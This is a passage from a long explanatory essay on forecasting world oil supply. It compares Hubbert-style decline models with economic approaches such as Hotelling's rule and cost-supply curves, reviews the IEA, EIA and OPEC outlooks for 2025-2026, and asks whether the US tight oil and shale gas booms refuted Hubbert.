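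Dittmar also supports the 6% with earlier IEA studies, which found that older fields eventually decline by about that much. But those rates were for individual fields, and a whole region declines that fast only if it has few new fields to open. This was roughly true of the North Sea but not of the United States. Dittmar acknowledges that US conventional output had fallen more slowly than his rule implies, and attributes this to the new fields. He still projects that US conventional output will decline by 3% a year from 2016 and by 6% a year from 2021.

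The rule gives the speed of decline but not the date when it begins. To estimate the date, Dittmar uses the recent trend in output and the R/P ratio. A ratio below 15 years means the 6% decline has started or is about to, and a ratio above 25 to 30 years means the plateau can last for many more years or output can grow. The lower threshold makes sense because a region whose output falls by 6% a year forever will produce a total of about 17 (1/0.06) times its present annual output. However, the R/P ratio depends on the official reserve figures that he set out to avoid.

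Some of his dates also reflect judgements about politics and technology. He assumed that Brazil's output had reached its plateau and would decline from 2016, because large-scale development of its deep-sea fields seemed unlikely to begin soon. The IEA now names Brazil first among the countries where growth in ultra-deepwater output has offset shallow-water declines since 2000.

### The Persian Gulf and the other liquids

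None of these rules of decline suits the Persian Gulf. The six OPEC members there produced 23.4 mb/d in 2014, or about 8.5 Gb a year, and reported reserves of about 800 Gb, enough for 94 years at that rate. A bell curve based on such a total would show output rising for decades, but these governments can earn large profits while producing less than they could.

Dittmar therefore assumes that Gulf output stays at 24 mb/d until 2050, give or take 2.5 mb/d. This would require about 310 Gb, which the region probably has even if its reported reserves of 800 Gb are exaggerated. Some of that 800 Gb may be oil the countries have already produced, but subtracting all 230 Gb of their output over 35 years still leaves 570 Gb. Laherrère's proposed cut of 300 Gb alone would leave 500 Gb. The reserves would fall short only if both corrections applied in full, which would leave 270 Gb.

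Dittmar assumes flat Gulf output because he thinks the Gulf states have little incentive to invest in more capacity. Much of his forecast depends on this judgement about economics and politics. In his forecast, the Gulf's share of the world's conventional oil rises from a third in 2014 to nearly three-quarters by 2050, because output everywhere else keeps shrinking. Under Campbell's swing rule, the Gulf instead raises output whenever the world needs more. The same reserves can therefore produce either a long period of flat output or a rise followed by an earlier and steeper fall.

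The other liquids also lack a reliable curve. Canada's oil sands hold about 167 Gb, but output depends on how many mines and steam plants companies build, so a URR helps little in predicting it. Dittmar sets upper limits, which he describes as guesses. He assumes NGLs will rise from 10.1 mb/d in 2014 to a plateau of 13 mb/d in the 2020s, and tight oil and oil sands together from 6.8 mb/d to at most 11 mb/d in 2030. Biofuels and liquids from coal stay at or below 3 mb/d, and he adds about 2.5 mb/d for refinery gains.

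His limit for US tight oil was 5 mb/d, in line with official projections at the time. According to the IEA, the world produced 10 mb/d of tight oil in 2024, more than 90% of it in the United States. US output was therefore over 4 mb/d above his limit within ten years, a larger error than the margin he allowed for the Persian Gulf.

### The fall without investment

The IEA also estimates natural decline, which is how fast output would fall if companies kept running their fields but stopped all capital spending, including on new wells. This almost never happens, so nobody can measure it directly. Instead, the agency estimates how much extra oil comes from investment in existing fields and subtracts that from actual output. For conventional fields past their peak, this gives a natural decline of about 8.5% a year, compared with an observed decline of 5.6%.

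The IEA estimates that if all investment stopped, world oil output would fall by about 8% a year over the next decade, or more than 5.5 mb/d each year. This natural decline would reduce output to 42 mb/d in 2035 and 15 mb/d in 2050. If investment had stopped in 2010, the yearly loss would have been about 4 mb/d. The loss is larger today mostly because of tight oil and higher total output, and to a lesser extent because of NGLs and deepwater fields.

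Output from tight oil wells declines fastest by far. A typical well produces about 80% of its oil in its first two years, compared with less than 10% for a conventional well. If companies had completed no new wells after the end of 2025, US tight oil output would have fallen by 35% within a year and another 18% the year after. More than three-quarters of the new wells in 2025 only made up for declines at older ones. A region's tight oil output can therefore keep growing as long as companies drill fast enough, but start falling within months when they stop.

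An 8% decline is thus a measure of how much investment the world needs, and it would be a mistake to read it as a forecast. The IEA adds up what companies would produce in 2035 if they kept investing in existing fields, tight oil and oil sands, and completed the projects they have already approved:

| Source of output in 2035 | mb/d |
| --- | --- |
| Existing fields with no further investment | 42 |
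| Investment in conventional fields past their peak | 10 |
| Legacy fields and fields still building up | 5 |
| Approved conventional projects not yet producing | 7 |
| Investment in tight oil, oil sands and similar sources | 18 |
| Total | 82 |

On the same assumptions, output falls to 51 mb/d by 2050, an average decline of about 3% a year from 2025. Keeping output at today's level would take another 47 mb/d from new conventional projects. About 28 mb/d of that could come from 230 Gb of oil that companies have found but not yet decided to develop. The other 19 mb/d would have to come from undiscovered fields, and explorers would need to find about 10 Gb a year, slightly more than they have managed over the past five years. A new project now takes almost twenty years on average from exploration licence to first oil.

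## How economic forecasts set future oil output

Whether companies open enough new fields to offset decline in old ones depends largely on how much they expect to earn from the new fields. Economic forecasters build their models around these expected earnings, which Hubbert's curve leaves out. Like Hubbert's model, though, the oldest economic theory of oil supply assumes a fixed amount of oil in the ground.

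### Hotelling's rule

In 1931 the American economist Harold Hotelling asked how fast the owner of an exhaustible resource should extract it. An owner can sell a barrel today and put the profit in the bank, or leave the barrel in the ground and sell it later. If the profit per barrel grows more slowly than money in the bank, selling now is better. If it grows faster, waiting pays. When many owners sell at once, today's price falls, and when many wait, it rises. The market settles only when both choices are equally good, which means that the price minus the extraction cost rises at the rate of interest. This is Hotelling's rule. With price p, extraction cost c and interest rate r:

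p(t) − c = (p(0) − c)(1 + r)^t

An imaginary region has 10 Gb of oil and only two periods in which to sell it, about ten years apart. Extraction costs $20 a barrel, and money in the bank grows by 50% between the periods. Buyers take more when oil is cheaper, so the price in each period is $100 a barrel minus $10 for every Gb sold in that period.

If the owners sold 5 Gb in each period, the price would be $50 and the profit $30 per barrel. But $30 earned in the first period grows to $45 by the second, so each owner would want to sell more at the start. The market settles when they sell 5.6 Gb at $44 and then 4.4 Gb at $56. Profit per barrel then rises by exactly 50%, from $24 to $36, but the price rises by only 27% because the extraction cost stays the same.

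Output falls in this example, but it can also rise. If buyers in the second period are richer and will pay $30 more for any given amount, the owners sell 4.4 Gb in the first period and 5.6 Gb in the second. Growing demand can therefore make output rise for a time even when everyone knows exactly how much oil there is.

If the region instead has 20 Gb and the original buyers, they take only 8 Gb in each period, even at the extraction cost of $20, so 4 Gb is never extracted. Owners gain nothing by saving a barrel for later, and the price equals the extraction cost in both periods. Hotelling's rule affects the price only if owners expect the oil to run short.

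Mercure and Salas (2012), in *On the global economic potentials and marginal costs of non-renewable resources*, doubt that real companies follow Hotelling's rule. A company would need perfect foresight and knowledge of the amount, location and quality of all the oil it has rights to. Norgaard called this the Mayflower problem in 1990, because the settlers who landed at Plymouth couldn't farm America's best land first without knowing where it was. Mercure and Salas also find no clear evidence in the literature that energy or mining companies behave as Hotelling prescribed. His theory still helps explain why an owner might leave profitable oil in the ground, which a Hubbert curve can't represent.

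### Reserves as an inventory

Morris Adelman, an economist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, thought forecasts shouldn't start from a fixed stock of oil. He treated proved reserves as an inventory that companies draw down by pumping and refill by paying for exploration, new wells and better recovery. Nobody knows how much oil the earth originally held, but Adelman thought the figure was unnecessary because the industry will stop when the next barrel costs more to find and develop than buyers will pay, and will leave the rest in the ground. In his view, oil isn't becoming scarce as long as the cost of replacing a barrel stays low, however much people have burned.

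Norway fitted this description for a while. In the thirty years after 1983, it produced about three and a half times its 1983 reserves and still had reserves left. But its output fell steeply after 2004, despite mostly high prices. Adelman's view explains why the 1983 reserves did not limit how much oil Norway could produce, but it gives no way to predict when replacing reserves will become too slow or too expensive. A low replacement cost today is weak evidence about the cost in twenty years.

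Hubbert-style forecasters would add that much of the oil that replenishes reserves had already been found and was only re-estimated, because revised estimates for old fields have often added more oil than new discoveries have. Adelman's defenders can reply that companies also spend money to increase reserves in old fields, by drilling more wells or injecting steam. Both explanations probably account for some of the growth, but nobody knows how much each contributes.

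### Cost-supply curves

Economists can keep a finite resource in their models without treating the recoverable part as fixed. They rank all of a region's oil by what it costs to extract and add up how much is available at or below each cost. The result is a cost-supply curve (Mercure and Salas call it a cost-quantity curve when it describes a stock such as oil). Here is one for another imaginary region:

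| Extraction cost per barrel | Oil in this range (Gb) | Running total (Gb) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Under $30 | 100 | 100 |
| $30–60 | 60 | 160 |
| $60–90 | 80 | 240 |
| Over $90 | 160 | 400 |

Companies can profitably extract 160 billion barrels of oil at $60 a barrel and 240 billion at $90, so an estimate of the region's ultimately recoverable resources (URR) is meaningful only for a given oil price.

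Companies don't extract oil in strict order of cost. As Mercure and Salas point out, oil projects running at the same time have a wide range of costs, and the price determines how high that range extends. Their model gives oil at each cost a probability of extraction that depends on the price. The probability is high for cheap oil and drops away for oil that costs more to produce than the market price. This drop separates reserves from the rest of the resource.

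Mercure and Salas can calculate how much oil companies will produce at a given price, or what price is needed to meet a given demand. As a simplified example of the second calculation, suppose companies in the imaginary region can extract a twentieth of their reserves each year, and buyers want 8 Gb a year. At $60, reserves are 160 Gb, which is just enough. Five years later, companies have extracted 40 Gb. To keep output at 8 Gb a year, the price must rise enough to add another 40 Gb to reserves from the oil that costs $60–90 to extract. If costs are evenly distributed within that range, the price must rise to about $75, and after another five years to $90.

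In this calculation, depletion raises the price without changing output as long as costlier oil exists and buyers keep paying. But buyers may stop paying if oil gets too expensive. Power companies, for example, can burn coal instead, though they first have to replace working equipment. Mercure and Salas therefore treat their runs with fixed demand as extreme cases. Their more realistic runs let power companies change technology and so avoid some of the price rise. Mercure and Salas also leave out speculation and wars, so the calculated price is the lowest at which producers can meet demand in the long run.

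Extraction is also irreversible. If the price falls back to $60 after ten years, the cheap oil that companies have already extracted is gone, so output is lower than it was at $60 before. Output therefore depends on past prices as well as the current price.

Canada's oil sands are the clearest case of production at the edge of profitability. Mercure and Salas put the threshold at $85–95 a barrel and describe how activity surged when the oil price rose above it, stopped when the price dipped in 2008 and resumed in 2009.

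### Inside an agency model

The IEA's forecasters use the Global Energy and Climate Model, a far more detailed version of the same idea. They start by estimating how much oil each activity will need, from driving to making plastics, based on assumptions about population, economic growth, policy and the cost of technology.

Forecasts of oil demand are sensitive to assumptions about electric cars. A country with 10 million petrol cars that each drive 12,000 km a year and burn 7 litres per 100 km would use about 145,000 barrels a day for those cars. Suppose that over twenty years, rising incomes increase the number of cars to 15 million, and better engines cut fuel use to 6 litres per 100 km. If 40% of the cars are electric by then, the cars use 23% less oil than at the start. If only 10% are electric, they use 16% more. In the IEA's 2025 scenario with the highest demand, Asianet Newsable reports,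 electric cars level off at around 40% of sales after 2035, but it takes many years for a share of sales to become a similar share of the cars on the road.

The forecasters then estimate how much of this demand existing fields can meet as they decline. According to the IEA's figures, existing sources and approved projects would supply about 82 mb/d in 2035 with continued investment. Demand in the highest scenario is 105 mb/d that year, so new projects would have to supply the remaining 23 mb/d. S&P Global reports that the IEA's own estimate is similar, at 25 mb/d from new projects over the next decade.

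The IEA's modellers choose these projects much as an oil company would. They estimate the costs, taxes and output of each type of project, discount the future earnings to their value today, and assume that the most profitable projects go ahead first. They also limit how fast output can grow in any one country.

Modellers look for the price at which new projects fill the gap. Suppose the gap is 10 mb/d at a price of $60 and shrinks by 0.5 mb/d for every $10 increase, as consumers cut back. Four batches of new projects could each supply 4 mb/d, and they break even at $40, $55, $70 and $90. At $60, only the first two batches are profitable, and they supply 8 mb/d, which is 2 mb/d short. The modellers then raise the price to $70, which shrinks the gap to 9.5 mb/d. Companies fill it with the first two batches and 1.5 mb/d of the third.

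Geology affects the forecast through the decline of existing fields and the size and cost of each batch. If the $55 batch holds only 1 mb/d, companies can supply at most 9 mb/d at $70, which is 0.5 mb/d less than consumers want. The market balances at $80, where consumers want only 9 mb/d. The world has lost 3 mb/d of fairly cheap oil, but output is only 0.5 mb/d lower because more expensive projects have replaced most of it.

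A model of this kind cannot produce a lasting shortage, because the modellers adjust the price until supply equals demand. Similarly, a single logistic curve cannot produce a second peak. In both cases the forecaster's choice of model excludes the outcome before any data are considered, so its absence from the forecast is not a finding.

Modellers assume that the more expensive batches hold enough oil and that companies will invest in time, but the real market may not meet these conditions. New conventional projects take almost twenty years, so some of the projects that fill the gap in the 2040s need investment soon, when investors can only guess the future price. The amount of investment needed also depends on the demand scenario. S&P Global notes that the IEA thought the risk of underinvestment had "receded" in its 2024 outlook, when it expected demand to peak by 2030. A year later, after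 adding a scenario in which demand grows, the IEA was calling for the 25 mb/d.

Economic forecasts have to treat the Persian Gulf separately, as Hubbert-style forecasts do. Its oil is among the cheapest in the world to produce, so a forecast that ranked projects strictly by profit would put the Gulf's first and include few costly projects elsewhere. But Gulf governments hold output back, so forecasters have to assume how much they will choose to sell.

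### How the EIA and OPEC differ

The EIA bases its long-term outlooks on a reference case that assumes current laws and regulations stay in place. Its analysts then vary one assumption at a time, with side cases for faster or slower economic growth and for higher or lower oil prices. In the price cases, they choose a price path and model how consumers and producers respond, whereas the IEA's modellers look for the price that balances supply and demand.

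EIA analysts have also combined the two kinds of forecast. In their 2000 world forecast, demand set the path of output up to the peak, and the ultimately recoverable resource (URR) determined when the peak came.

The central projection in OPEC's yearly *World Oil Outlook* is usually the highest of the major ones. OPEC's members get much of their government income from oil (MarineLink, *OPEC Maintains Robust Oil Growth Forecast Over Next Four Years*, 2026), so they have an interest in persuading investors and governments that demand will last. That is a reason to check the projection's assumptions, though it doesn't make them wrong.

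Economic forecasts differ mainly in their assumptions about what governments will do. OPEC's 2026 outlook cites policy changes in the United States, Europe and elsewhere, including reversals of earlier measures, along with growth in India, the Middle East, Africa and Latin America.

### The outlooks of 2025 and 2026

The IEA's two main exploratory scenarios differ in which policies they include. Evans explains that the current policies scenario covers only measures that governments have already passed or brought into force. The stated policies scenario adds measures that are firmly developed but not yet in force, and leaves out pledges with no firm policy behind them.

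In the IEA's current policies scenario, oil demand rises from 100 mb/d in 2024 to 105 mb/d in 2035 and 113 mb/d in 2050, according to Argus Media's *IEA's WEO brings back no-peak oil scenario* (2025). Petrochemicals, aviation and trucks drive most of the growth. S&P Global reports that the oil price in this scenario exceeds $100 a barrel by 2050, as one would expect if companies have to develop increasingly expensive oil. In the stated policies scenario, demand peaks at about 102 mb/d around 2030.

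The IEA published its 2026 edition in November, after the Gulf crisis had cut off a large part of the region's exports. It now projects demand of just over 101 mb/d in 2035 under stated policies, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Iran war could slash global oil demand by over 4% by 2035*. In the new Additional Response Case, governments react to the crisis by speeding up electrification and efficiency, and demand falls to 97 mb/d in 2035 and 85 mb/d in 2050. Electric vehicles alone displace more than 11 mb/d. Evans reports little change in the main scenarios, so the path under current policies is probably still close to the 2025 figures.

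OPEC's latest demand forecasts are much higher, at 113.3 million barrels a day in 2030, 121.7 million in 2040 and 124.1 million in 2050, with no peak (Novruz 2026, *OPEC*).

| Outlook | Starting level | 2030 | 2035 | 2040 | 2050 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OPEC, 2026 | 105.1 (2025) | 113.3 | – | 121.7 | 124.1 |
| IEA current policies, 2025 | 100 (2024) | – | 105 | – | 113 |
| IEA stated policies, 2025 | 100 (2024) | about 102 (peak) | – | – | – |
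| IEA stated policies, 2026 | – | – | just over 101 | – | – |
| IEA Additional Response Case, 2026 | – | – | 97 | – | 85 |

(All figures are world oil demand in mb/d.)

OPEC's figure for 2050 is 11 mb/d above the IEA's current policies scenario, but about 5 mb/d of that gap already exists in their base years. Most of this initial gap probably arises because they count different liquids and use base years one year apart. The other 6 mb/d or so comes from the difference in projected growth to 2050, which is 19 mb/d for OPEC and 13 mb/d for the IEA.

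Demand growth also slows sharply in OPEC's forecast, from 1.5% a year up to 2030 to 0.7% a year in the 2030s and only 0.2% a year in the 2040s. Demand does not peak before 2050, but it would soon afterwards if growth kept slowing at a similar pace. Demand in the industrialised OECD countries falls by almost 8 mb/d between 2025 and 2050, while demand elsewhere rises by almost 27 mb/d. Road transport adds 5.7 mb/d, so the forecast depends heavily on how many drivers in poorer countries buy petrol and diesel vehicles.

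The IEA and OPEC disagree even about current oil demand. In September 2026 the IEA expected demand to fall by 2.5 mb/d that year (Hindustan Times, *U.S.-Iran Escalation to Delay Oil Flow Recovery Into Next Year, IEA Says*, 2026). A month later OPEC still expected a rise of 0.2 mb/d (Enerdata, *OPEC sees global oil demand growth at 0.2 mb/d in 2026*, 2026). Because both forecasts are for the current year, long-term assumptions, such as how many electric cars there will be in 2050, can't explain the 2.7 mb/d gap.

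Such paths imply a minimum URR, which can be compared with published estimates. Under current policies, the world would use about 1,000 Gb between 2024 and 2050. It had produced 1,128 Gb by the end of 2007 and has produced about 560 Gb since, at around 90 mb/d, so the total in 2050 would be about 2,700 Gb. Even if output then fell by 6% a year from 113 mb/d, producers would extract another 690 Gb. The scenario therefore needs a URR of at least about 3,400 Gb, counting tight oil, oil sands and NGLs. (Subtracting biofuels and refinery gains would lower this slightly.) That is far more than Campbell's estimates, about equal to the USGS total from 2000, and well below the 5,000 Gb that Laherrère and colleagues now give for all liquids. The total is plausible, but it gives little indication of whether companies can extract the oil at that rate.

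The Gulf crisis affects Hubbert-style and economic forecasts differently. By the time of the 2026 outlook, the region had lost 2.8 Gb of output, according to The Jerusalem Post, or about 26 days of world supply. In a Hubbert-style model, that oil stays in the ground to be produced later, so the world peak hardly moves. In the Additional Response Case, the crisis has a lasting effect on demand, which in 2035 is 4.4 mb/d (1.6 Gb a year) lower than under stated policies. At that rate, the reduction in demand would exceed the lost Gulf output in less than two years.

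### Why a scenario is not a prediction

The IEA's *World Energy Outlook 2025* presents several scenarios, "none of which is a forecast". For the current and stated policies scenarios, the agency's modellers set starting conditions and calculate the results. For a third scenario, they start from the world reaching net-zero emissions by 2050 and work backwards to find what that would require.

A scenario is an if-then statement. If governments add no new policies, and if growth and technology develop as the modellers assume, demand reaches 113 mb/d in 2050. That statement would still be true if new laws held demand to 95 mb/d. The IEA attaches no probabilities to its scenarios, so the gap between them is not a margin of error, and their average is not a best guess. Scenarios are therefore harder to test than Hubbert's forecast for the United States, which gave a date for the peak.

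People still read scenarios as predictions, and the choice of scenarios affects what they conclude. Bloomberg Law's *IEA Now Says Oil Consumption Could Keep Growing to 2050* (2025) reports that demand levelled off or fell within the decade in all three of the IEA's 2024 scenarios. The 2025 edition brought back the current policies scenario after a five-year absence, and Dourian notes that this scenario drew more comment than any other part. Evans attributes the revival to pressure from the Trump administration, and Asianet Newsable reports that US Republicans had threatened to withdraw funding from the agency. The published scenarios now included one with no peak before 2050, although nobody had found a large new oil province in the meantime.

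NCEA (2026), a paper from a US think tank, welcomes the change. It argues that every scenario in earlier editions assumed governments would meet their goals, so none showed the path the world was actually on. Evans objects that the current policies scenario in effect assumes that governments everywhere will abandon their plans for new policies. Both criticisms have merit, because governments often miss their targets but have rarely gone 25 years without passing an energy law.

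The current policies scenario isn't an upper limit either, because governments can repeal laws, and OPEC's economists expect some to do so. The five scenarios in the 2026 edition also don't differ very much for fossil fuels as a whole. Beer (2026), in *IEA Sees Permanent Change in Energy Use, Mixed Prospects for Fossil Fuels*, finds only incremental reductions in demand in four of them.

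## What price and technology do to supply

When the oil price rises, companies drill more. Hubbert-style and economic forecasters agree on this but disagree about where the extra oil comes from. If higher prices and better methods enlarge the total amount that can ever be recovered (the URR), the peak can come later and higher. If they only speed up the extraction of a nearly fixed amount, each extra barrel produced today leaves one less for later, and the decline will be steeper.

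Over time, a single region's production can show whether a new drilling method has increased the URR or only sped up extraction. Suppose a region has 10 Gb left and the method doubles its output from 0.5 to 1 Gb a year. If the method only speeds up extraction, the oil runs out after ten years instead of twenty. If the region still produces 1 Gb in the eleventh year, the URR has grown. Enough time has passed in the United States to apply this test to both oil and natural gas.

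### The tight oil boom

After 2008, companies combined horizontal drilling and hydraulic fracturing on a large scale to produce oil from rock that had yielded almost none before.

The table below converts Deming's yearly totals for 1970 to 2019. Total output for 2023 and 2024 comes from Rigzone's *EIA Still Sees USA Oil Output Falling Next Year*, and for 2025 from the EIA's *United States on track for record crude oil production in 2026* (2026). The tight oil figures are from the EIA's *How much shale (tight) oil is produced in the United States* and *Crude Oil and Natural Gas Production from Shale and Tight Formations*.

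| Year | US crude output | Tight oil | Everything else |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1970 | 9.6 | – | – |
| 2008 | 4.9 | – | – |
| 2018 | 11.0 | – | – |
| 2019 | 12.3 | – | – |
| 2023 | 12.9 | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| 2024 | 13.2 | 8.9 | 4.3 |
| 2025 | 13.7 | – | – |

(All figures are in mb/d.)

US output passed its 1970 peak in 2018. Tight oil accounts for nearly all of the growth. Tight oil production rose from 0.8 to 8.9 mb/d between 2010 and 2024, while older kinds of onshore production in the Lower 48 fell from 2.6 to 2.1 mb/d, according to the EIA's *Tight oil production in Permian drives growth in onshore U.S. Lower 48*.

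High prices helped to start the boom. West Texas Intermediate (WTI), the US benchmark crude, averaged more than $90 a barrel every year from 2011 to 2014. But US output slipped only briefly when the average price fell below $50 in 2015 and 2016, and it reached a record in 2018, when WTI averaged about $65. Price alone can't explain the growth, because companies had learned to produce more oil at about two-thirds of the earlier price.

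Higher prices had much less effect on supply in the 1970s. OPEC raised the world price far above the US domestic price in 1973, and the Iranian Revolution pushed it up again in 1979, yet US output continued to fall. Cavallo, in the Oil & Gas Journal, gives two reasons. Finding and producing oil cost at least 25% more in the United States than abroad in the early 1980s, and companies had already used up the oil that was easiest to reach with the technology of the time. The North Sea's decline after 2004, despite mostly high prices, looks similar. High prices seem to raise output a lot only where a new method is ready to use.

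### Faster drilling or more oil?

Recent US forecasts show how quickly price affects tight oil. In January 2026 the EIA (2026) expected US output to fall to 13.3 mb/d in 2027. Then the Gulf crisis raised prices, and by October the EIA's *Short-Term Energy Outlook* (2026) put the 2027 figure at 14.3 mb/d. The EIA expected Brent, the international benchmark, to average $96 in 2026, up from $69 the year before. In a March survey that the EIA cites, oil executives put the break-even price at $63–69 in the two main parts of the Permian Basin, the largest tight oil region. WTI averaged $65 in 2025, barely covering those costs, and rose to $84 over the first eight months of 2026.

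That extra 1 mb/d doesn't show that the URR has grown, because companies may just be drilling the same sites sooner. In April, the EIA's *AEO2026 Narrative* (2026) projected that companies would run out of the best sites, which the industry calls prime acreage, and move to areas where wells cost more or yield less. According to Reuters' *US crude output to fall next decade on sub-$70 Brent price forecast* (2026), that outlook had US output peaking at 13.62 mb/d in 2027, but the latest figure for 2025 is already higher.

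The same outlook lets one compare the effects of price and geology. In most of its cases, US output in 2050 is between 12.4 and 12.7 mb/d. In one case, the government drops its 2024 vehicle standards, Americans use more oil, and Brent reaches $95 in 2050 instead of $87. This raises US output by only 2%, partly because US refineries use more imported oil and more domestic oil that would otherwise have been exported.

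Changing the assumptions about supply has a far larger effect. In one case in the EIA's *Annual Energy Outlook 2026* (2026), each tight oil well yields 50% more over its lifetime, and US output reaches 18.7 mb/d in 2050 even though Brent never exceeds $74. In the opposite case, output falls to 6.4 mb/d even though Brent rises to about $107. The EIA's model is economic, but its long-run US results depend mostly on how much oil a well can recover, which nobody knows decades in advance.

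### Did tight oil refute Hubbert?

Deming argues that the 1970 peak and the 38-year decline in US output supported Hubbert's theory, but that people mistook this support for proof. Output then rose again, reaching 4.5 billion barrels in 2019. By his calculation, that was more than 13 times the output on Hubbert's preferred curve for that year and more than 6 times the output on the higher curve. Cumulative production reached 239 billion barrels by the end of 2021, well above the 200 billion that Hubbert had offered as a generous estimate of the total recoverable oil.

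Deming also argues that Hubbert's forgotten critics deserve credit. In 1957 Richard Gonzalez wrote that better techniques and new discoveries would prove estimates of 150 to 200 Gb too low, and he called the Interior Department's figure of 300 Gb reasonable. His forecast has held up well. At about 5 Gb a year, cumulative US production would pass 300 Gb around 2034. Vincent McKelvey, who later directed the USGS, wrote in 1959 that ingenuity could increase resources "to an unpredictable extent". Deming says McKelvey was right, but no production record could have disproved that claim.

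Deming's case about the total amount of oil is very strong, even without tight oil, which had contributed only about 22 Gb by the end of 2021. Some of his other evidence is weaker. He calls the negative oil price of April 2020 a symbolic stake through the heart of the theory, but the price fell because the pandemic had destroyed demand and traders had run out of storage, so it is little evidence of how much oil can eventually be recovered.

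Hubbert's defenders can reply that he was forecasting conventional oil, and that conventional output followed its curve. Modis (2024), in *Forecasting Energy Needs with Logistics*, makes this argument with data up to May 2018. He treats oil from fracking as a new kind of oil with its own logistic curve. Oil from older methods follows another logistic curve, which was 85% complete by early 2018, and he estimates that his projection of its final total is accurate to within 2.8%.

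The fit is less impressive than that margin suggests. The curve's midpoint, which marks peak production, is June 1976, six years after the real peak. Modis fitted cumulative production, which hardly shows a few years of unusually high or low output.

His forecasts for 2025 have also failed:

| | Modis's forecast for 2025 | Latest full-year output |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Older methods | 2.4 | 4.3 (2024) |
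| Fracking | 5.6 | 8.9 (2024) |
| Total | 7.9 | 13.7 (2025) |

(All figures are in mb/d.)

Conventional output would have had to fall by almost half in one year to match the forecast. Instead, it has barely changed in a decade; Dittmar's figure for 2014 was 4.5 mb/d. New fields are still offsetting the decline of old ones. The EIA reports that output from federal waters in the Gulf of Mexico was 10% higher in the first half of 2026 than a year earlier, mainly because of four new projects. In Alaska, where output had fallen for decades, the EIA (2026) expects growth of 13% in 2027.

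The fracking curve has a similar problem. Modis's yearly forecasts imply a URR of roughly 40 Gb for fracked oil, and he estimates that the country had produced 30% of that, or about 12 Gb, by early 2018. Tight oil output has averaged around 8 mb/d since then, which adds 26 Gb by the end of 2026. Cumulative production should therefore pass 40 Gb in 2027, with output still close to its record. Modis allowed for an error of 30% either way, but at that rate production would pass even the upper limit in about 2031.

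The reply would be flawed even if conventional output had followed the curve, because a forecaster who can give each new kind of oil its own curve after it appears can never be wrong about the old kinds. It is fairer to exclude categories in advance, as Campbell did with deepwater, heavy and polar oil. But such a forecast covers only part of the oil supply, since refineries can also use tight oil.

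Reported conventional output also depends partly on how an agency classifies rocks. The EIA recently changed which Permian formations it counts as tight, which raised its figure for 2025 tight oil output by 0.2 mb/d with no change in actual production. That difference is far too small to make Modis's forecast correct.

### The forecast for natural gas

Hubbert used the same method for US natural gas. According to the Oil & Gas Journal, he estimated a URR of 1,000 trillion cubic feet (tcf), which put the peak at about 1976. Output peaked in the early 1970s, at about 22 tcf a year, so for a while this forecast looked as good as the one for oil.

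Cavallo thinks regulation strongly influenced when US gas output peaked. The Federal Power Commission set the price of gas sold across state lines, and in the 1960s oil cost 3.5 times as much as gas for the same amount of energy, so companies had little reason to look for gas. Most gas came up along with oil, so gas output peaked soon after oil output did. The forecast date was roughly right, but a price ceiling that the model does not include largely caused the peak.

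Regulators then let the price of natural gas rise nearly sixfold between 1973 and 1983. Output fell at first and then gradually stabilised. By 2005, before shale gas contributed much, output was about twice the level on Hubbert's curve. The USGS had by then estimated the country's conventional gas alone at about 1,900 tcf.

Shale fracking widened the gap. The EIA puts US gas output at 107 billion cubic feet a day in 2025, or 39 tcf for the year. A logistic curve with a URR of 1,000 tcf and a peak in 1976 gives at most about 4.6 tcf for 2025 at any growth rate, less than an eighth of actual output.

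Gas is a clearer case than oil because output grew without a high price. At the average 2025 prices in the EIA's October outlook, oil cost about 3.4 times as much as gas for the same energy, almost the same ratio as under the price controls of the 1960s. Yet companies were producing nearly twice as much gas as in the early 1970s. Higher prices can't account for that, so the cost of producing gas must have fallen.

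Cavallo suggests that Hubbert-style forecasters can accommodate such cases by treating the URR in the formula as the amount that is easily accessible under present technology, politics and prices. Oil that companies can extract only slowly, such as much of the reserve growth in old fields, then has little effect on the date of the peak. This is a sensible reading of the 1970 peak, but the forecast then depends on those conditions staying much the same, and forecasters can't tell from past output when they will change.

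### Putting price into the curve

Several economists have tried to build models in which both depletion and price affect output, and Brandt reviews the main ones. The simplest change is to let the URR in Hubbert's equation vary. In 1982 Uri made it depend on recent oil prices and a term for technological progress. Robert Kaufmann objected that in the long run this URR rises in line with the price, so a high enough price would yield any amount of oil.

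Kaufmann's own model from 1991 keeps the URR fixed. He fitted a logistic curve to output in the Lower 48 and then used economic variables to explain why actual output was above or below it. These included oil prices over the previous five years, the price of oil relative to gas, and how much of their capacity Texas regulators let producers use. The model matches past output well, but it assumes that geology determines the trend and that prices cause only temporary departures from it, so it can't be used to test whether prices change the trend.

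In 2001 Kaufmann and Cutler Cleveland dropped the bell curve. Their model for the Lower 48 uses the average cost of producing a barrel, adjusted for inflation. This cost fell for decades as technology improved, reached its lowest point in the mid-1960s, and rose sharply just before output peaked in 1970. They also let price increases and decreases have effects of different sizes, because a price spike can lead to changes that a later fall doesn't undo. The model reproduces yearly changes in output much better than Hubbert's curve does, and they concluded that Hubbert had been lucky because his peak happened to coincide with the rise in costs.

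Brandt doubts that anyone can separate the two explanations. Costs may have risen because companies had used up the easy oil, in which case the cost figures are an indirect measure of depletion. This is a good objection to the claim that Hubbert was merely lucky. Measuring cost still has an advantage over assuming a bell curve, because costs can fall again when someone invents a better method. But the forecaster must then predict future costs, which is about as hard as predicting the URR.

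Economists also disagree widely about how strongly supply responds to price. The usual measure is the price elasticity of supply, the percentage by which output rises when the price rises by 1%. Across seven early models, short-run estimates ranged from 0.31 to 3.9, which means a 10% price increase would raise supply by between about 3% and 39%. Some of this spread probably comes from differences in region and period. Depletion may be another cause. In Hashem Pesaran's 1990 model of UK oil, supply responds less to price as reserves run down, which would help explain why high prices did so little for North Sea production after 2004.

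*The Future of Oil*, a 2012 International Monetary Fund working paper by Jaromir Benes and colleagues, is the most ambitious attempt to combine the two views for the whole world. It starts from the straight line of Hubbert linearization and adds the effect of the oil price. A higher price lifts output above the line, partly after a delay of several years while companies develop new projects. A permanently higher price also increases the URR, the point where the line reaches zero. In a separate equation, demand rises with world income and falls with price, and the price adjusts until supply equals demand.

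Benes and colleagues concluded that output could keep growing slowly, but only if the real price of oil nearly doubled over the following decade. They stressed that the margin of error was wide. Brent averaged about $112 a barrel in 2012. In 2022, the year Russia invaded Ukraine, it averaged about $101, or roughly $79 in 2012 dollars, a real fall of almost a third. In 2025 it was down to $69 even before adjusting for inflation.

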